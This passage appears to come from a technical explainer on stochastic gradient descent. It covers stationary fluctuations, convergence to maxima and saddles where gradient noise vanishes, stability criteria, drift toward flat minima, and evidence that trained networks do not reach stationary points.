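With persistent noise and a constant step size, the iterates do not converge even at a minimum. On ½x² with noise of variance σ², a step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ². The two effects balance when the variance is

ησ²/(2 − η)

For σ = 1 and η = 0.1, x keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and a step size of 0.01 reduces this to 0.07. The distribution of x settles into a stationary distribution, which is one that another step leaves unchanged.

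Convergence stability does not cover these runs, because their limit points are not δ-stationary for small δ. Whether the iterates stay near the minimum depends on the size of the noise. On the double well ¼(x² − 1)², the slope between the top of the hill and the minimum at 1 reaches a magnitude of 0.385. With η = 0.1 and noise of ±0.3, the slope is larger than the noise on part of the way up the hill, so iterates that start near 1 stay between about 0.79 and 1.13 forever. With noise of ±0.5, a long enough run of pushes in one direction carries them over the hill, and this happens infinitely often with probability one.

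### A maximum that attracts the iterates

SGD can converge to a maximum when the noise vanishes there. Let each example's error be ½ax², where a is 1.9 or −2 with equal probability. The mean error is f(x) = −0.025x², which has its maximum at 0. With η = 0.5, gradient descent multiplies x by 1.025 at each step and moves away from 0. SGD multiplies x by either 0.05 or 2, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies x by 0.1, so over many steps x converges to 0 with probability 1.

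These two factors have a product of 0.1, so a typical pair of steps makes x ten times smaller. The average of the logarithms of the factors is ½ ln 0.1, or about −1.15. By the law of large numbers, ln|x| therefore falls by about 1.15 per step in the long run, and x tends to 0 with probability one. Averages of x over many runs behave quite differently. Starting from x = 1:

| Quantity | Factor per step | After 20 steps |
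|---|---|---|
| Typical size of x | 0.316 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mean of x | 1.025 | 1.64 |
| Mean of x² | 2.00125 | about 1,060,000 |

The large averages come from very few runs. In about one run in a million, x doubles 20 times in a row, which brings x² to about 10¹². Only about one run in 800 has x at 1 or above after 20 steps.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) proved the general condition in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. For errors of the form ½ax², where the curvature a is random and η is the learning rate, SGD converges to x = 0 in probability if the mean of ln|1 − ηa| is negative, whatever the sign of the mean curvature.

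The step size decides the outcome. In the example, the iterates leave the maximum when η is below about 0.026. Between 0.026 and 0.739 they converge to it, and above 0.739 they leave again because the steps overshoot. The lower limit follows from the approximation

mean of ln|1 − ηa| ≈ −η · (mean of a) − ½η² · (mean of a²)

The first term is the effect of the average curvature, which pushes the iterates away. The second comes from the fluctuations in a and always pulls them in. Because the second term contains η², it is negligible when η is small, and SGD then behaves like gradient descent.

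The escape is slow even at the best step size below 0.026, which is about 0.013. At that step size, x takes about 7,000 steps to grow tenfold, twice as many as gradient descent needs with the same step size. Ziyin and colleagues show that for suitable data, the escape can be arbitrarily slow at every step size up to 1.

If η shrank towards zero, the iterates would eventually escape, because η would fall below 0.026. But with η = 0.5, x typically becomes so small after about 650 steps that it rounds to zero and stays there, as in the chain of saddles.

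The avoidance theorem for persistent noise does not apply here because the noise disappears at the maximum. Far from 0, the noise is also large enough to send an iterate back. Ziyin and colleagues tested this by adding ¼x⁴ to each example's error, with a equal to 1 or −2 and η = 0.8. The average function then has minima at about ±0.71. Many runs started close to these minima, but none converged to either, and the iterates gathered at the maximum.

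### Two criteria of stability

In the example, the maximum is probabilistically stable under SGD but not mean-square stable. A point is mean-square stable if the expected squared distance from the iterates to it stays bounded, though some authors require this expectation to tend to zero. A point is probabilistically stable if the iterates converge to it in probability, meaning that the chance of finding them more than any fixed distance away tends to zero.

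A strict saddle or a maximum with negative curvature is never mean-square stable, even when SGD converges to it. Near it, the mean iterate follows gradient descent, so it moves away along the directions of negative curvature. The mean squared distance from the point is at least the square of the mean displacement, so it grows too. Ziyin and colleagues therefore use the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average change per step in the logarithm of the distance from the point. They show that, in the linear approximation, a stationary point where the noise vanishes is probabilistically stable if the exponent is negative and not stable if it is positive. For minima that fit all the data exactly, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar theorem about SGD itself rather than its linear approximation.

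The criteria also disagree at minima. Take the errors ½x² and 1.5x², whose curvatures are 1 and 3 and whose mean curvature is 2.

| What happens at the minimum | Step sizes |
|---|---|
| Mean square tends to zero under SGD | below 0.8 |
| Gradient descent converges | below 1 |
| SGD converges with probability one | below 1.33 |

With η = 1.2, gradient descent multiplies x by −1.4 and diverges. SGD multiplies it by −0.2 or −2.6, so log |x| decreases on average. Sampling noise can therefore keep the iterates at a minimum that is too sharp for gradient descent.

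Which criterion matters in practice depends on the function's shape around the point. An iterate that strays far away still returns if the function is exactly quadratic, but on another function it may fall into a different valley on the way. Such excursions are rare if the run starts close enough to the point. In the example with the maximum, a run from x = 0.01 has at most about a 1.2% chance of ever reaching 1.

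### How networks can end at saddles

Gradient noise often vanishes at the saddles of neural networks because of the networks' symmetries. For input x, a hidden unit with input weight w and output weight u contributes about uwx to the output when both weights are small. With squared error and target y, the loss near u = w = 0 is approximately a constant minus xy·uw. The derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both derivatives are zero at the origin for every example.

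Suppose xy is 1 for half the examples and −0.9 for the rest. Its average is 0.05, so the origin is a strict saddle, and the unit should learn the weak positive correlation. One step of SGD multiplies u + w by 1 + ηxy and u − w by 1 − ηxy. With η = 0.05, u + w slowly grows and the unit learns the correlation. For any η between about 0.11 and 1.44, both combinations shrink to zero and the unit stops contributing to the network's output.

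Ziyin and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain why long steps and noisy data leave many of a network's parameters unused. When they trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random, its convolutional layers became sparse in a similar range of settings. When the label noise was strong, accuracy was best close to the boundary of that range. In their theory, larger batches make the collapse less likely because they average out the noise. Ziyin and colleagues also suggest that the collapse is why transformers need short steps at the start of training, when the weights are small.

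In a smaller experiment, Ziyin and colleagues fitted w₂(w₁x)² to the input x = 1, whose target was −1 or 2 with equal probability. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, the weights reached the valley of global minima. With η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle at the origin, where the whole Hessian is zero.

The 2023 experiment used a network with one hidden unit, whose error has a sharp minimum, a flatter minimum and a saddle at the origin. With longer steps, SGD went to the saddle, as the Lyapunov exponent predicted. Mean-square stability predicts instead that SGD should move from the sharp minimum to the flatter one. The saddle generalised better than the flatter minimum.

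These cases show that SGD can settle at a saddle, but they give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary training. The 2021 paper describes its constructions as toy examples far from practice.

### Staying near a valley

In a valley of connected minima, the iterates can remain close to the valley while noise moves them along it. Ko and Li (2022), in *A Local Convergence Theory for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Method*, bound the probability that they stay close. They consider a compact set of minima and a neighbourhood of radius r around it in which stepping against the gradient never points away from the nearest minimum. The step sizes ηₙ must have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum Q. Let d be the starting distance from the set, σ² a bound on the noise variance for one example, and b the batch size. If the gradient's Lipschitz constant in the neighbourhood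 is 1, all iterates stay within r of the set with probability at least

1 − (e^Q/r²)(d² + σ²Q/b)

The proof tracks the squared distance to the set. The gradient step does not point away from the set, so the expected squared distance can grow only through terms containing ηₙ², which have a finite sum. An inequality for random sequences then bounds the probability that the distance ever exceeds r.

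The function ½(ρ − 1)², where ρ is the distance from the origin in the plane, has a ring of minima and meets the conditions for r = 0.5. With step sizes 0.1/n^0.75, a noise variance of 1 and a starting point 0.1 from the ring, the bound gives a probability of at least 85%. Using batches of ten raises this lower bound to about 95%.

The bound is conservative: as the step size approaches zero, it approaches 1 − d²/r², or 96% here, although gradient descent would stay near the ring with certainty. Ko and Li also prove that if the gradient always has a component towards the valley, the runs that stay nearby converge to a point in it with probability one. The point they reach depends on the noise.

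With constant step sizes and persistent noise, the iterates keep moving along connected minima. On f(x, y) = x², for example, the gradient pulls x back towards zero, but y follows a random walk. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) found that the weights of a small GPT model trained on a simplified text task similarly diffused along the flat directions of the Hessian and stayed confined along the sharp ones.

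### Drift towards flatter minima

Movement along a valley can have a preferred direction. In the valley of ½(xy − 1)², for example, each step could replace the target 1 with 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Each step still multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²e², but e is now xy minus the sampled target, so e² averages at least 0.25 wherever the iterate is. With η = 0.1, the mean of x² − y² falls by at least 0.25% per step and halves within about 280 steps. The iterates drift towards x = y, where the valley is flattest, and then fluctuate around it. If every example had the target 1, the noise would vanish on the valley floor and the drift would stop.

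Instability can also drive SGD out of sharp regions. At a minimum where the noise vanishes, variation in curvature between examples lowers the largest step size that is stable in mean square, from 1 to 0.8 in the earlier table. For networks, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) propose batch sharpness in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. This is the average curvature of a batch's error along that batch's own gradient. They prove that SGD becomes unstable once it is slightly above 2/η, even if the sharpness of f is lower. In their experiments, batch sharpness levels off near 2/η. This agrees with earlier experiments that Cohen and colleagues cite, in which both long steps and small batches led SGD to regions of lower sharpness.

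SGD is not always biased towards flat minima, however. Ziyin and colleagues constructed a function with two flatter and two sharper minima in which the noise acts only on the first coordinate and is proportional to it. The sharper minima lie where that coordinate is zero, so the noise vanishes there but persists at the flatter ones. If the noise is strong enough and SGD converges at all, it converges to a sharper minimum.

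### Where trained networks end

Large networks often stop improving without reaching a stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They estimated the full gradient from 160,000 images at a time to keep sampling noise from dominating the estimate. With the usual schedule, which divides the step size by ten every 30 passes through the data, the loss levelled off after each cut while the gradient norm stayed roughly constant. Training for 300 passes at a fixed step size did not reduce the gradient norm either.

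Kinks in the function cannot explain every case, because the gradient also did not go to zero for Transformer-XL, a language model that Zhang and colleagues describe as differentiable. It did go to zero on CIFAR-10, where the network could fit its training data.

A stationary distribution explains how the loss can stay steady while the gradient is nonzero. On a quadratic with curvature a and step size η, its mean squared gradient is ½ηa times the mean squared sampled gradient. Shorter steps would give smaller gradients if a and the noise were fixed, but in the ImageNet runs the gradients were larger because the sharpness and the noise both rose. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in loss per step tends to zero under fairly general conditions, including weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Their theorem does not show that the loss itself has a limit.

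The weights in such runs presumably keep moving until the learning-rate schedule makes the steps negligible. The trained model may still be predictable. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that statistics of the learned model can settle even if the weights do not.

In long language-model runs, the measured gradient can even grow. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, reports a model with 120 million parameters whose gradient norm more than doubled late in training. The cause was an interaction between weight decay and normalisation, an operation that makes the output of a layer independent of the overall scale of its weights. Halving such weights leaves the model unchanged but doubles the gradient. Under SGD with weight decay λ, gradient steps lengthen the weights and decay shortens them, until

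‖gradient‖/‖weights‖ = √(2λ/η)

Cutting η by a factor of 100 therefore raises this equilibrium ratio tenfold, although training may end before the weights reach it. A correction that reduces λ along with η removed most of the increase and gave a lower loss. The result shows that a fixed gradient threshold δ is a poor test of stationarity for these networks, because the same model can pass or fail depending on the scale of its weights. It does not show how far the weights were from a stationary point, because Defazio measured gradients on batches, and these are mostly noise.

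Negative curvature also remains. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. They adjusted the Hessian for the optimiser's rescaling of each weight and estimated its lowest eigenvalue over all the data, because the Hessian of a single batch exaggerates negative curvature. After the opening phase of training, the lowest eigenvalue was typically negative, with a magnitude at most a tenth of the largest eigenvalue's. Training on a quadratic model of f around such a checkpoint would diverge at every step size, yet the real training stayed stable.

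Cai and colleagues then cancelled the negative curvature and tested mean-square stability by simulation. At many checkpoints the step size was close to the largest stable value, but not after a large enough cut or with small batches. The negative curvature remained in these cases too.

Points beside a curved valley of minima, such as xy = 1, also have negative curvature, so negative curvature does not show that all these models were at saddles. At (1.1, 1), the negative eigenvalue is about 0.04 times the size of the largest eigenvalue, yet gradient descent from there goes straight to a minimum. Noise that keeps the iterates slightly off the valley floor could produce the same measurements.

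Negative eigenvalues are stronger evidence of a saddle when the gradient is also small. *WinQ* (2026) reports that language models trained with weights rounded to a few possible values ended near approximate stationary points with several negative eigenvalues.

Other networks do reach a minimum. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tracked the Hessian through a long plateau in the loss and the drop after it. In one setting, the largest and smallest eigenvalues on the plateau were about 2.8 and −0.005. After the drop, the smallest rose to about 0.0001. It changed from negative to positive in every setting tested.
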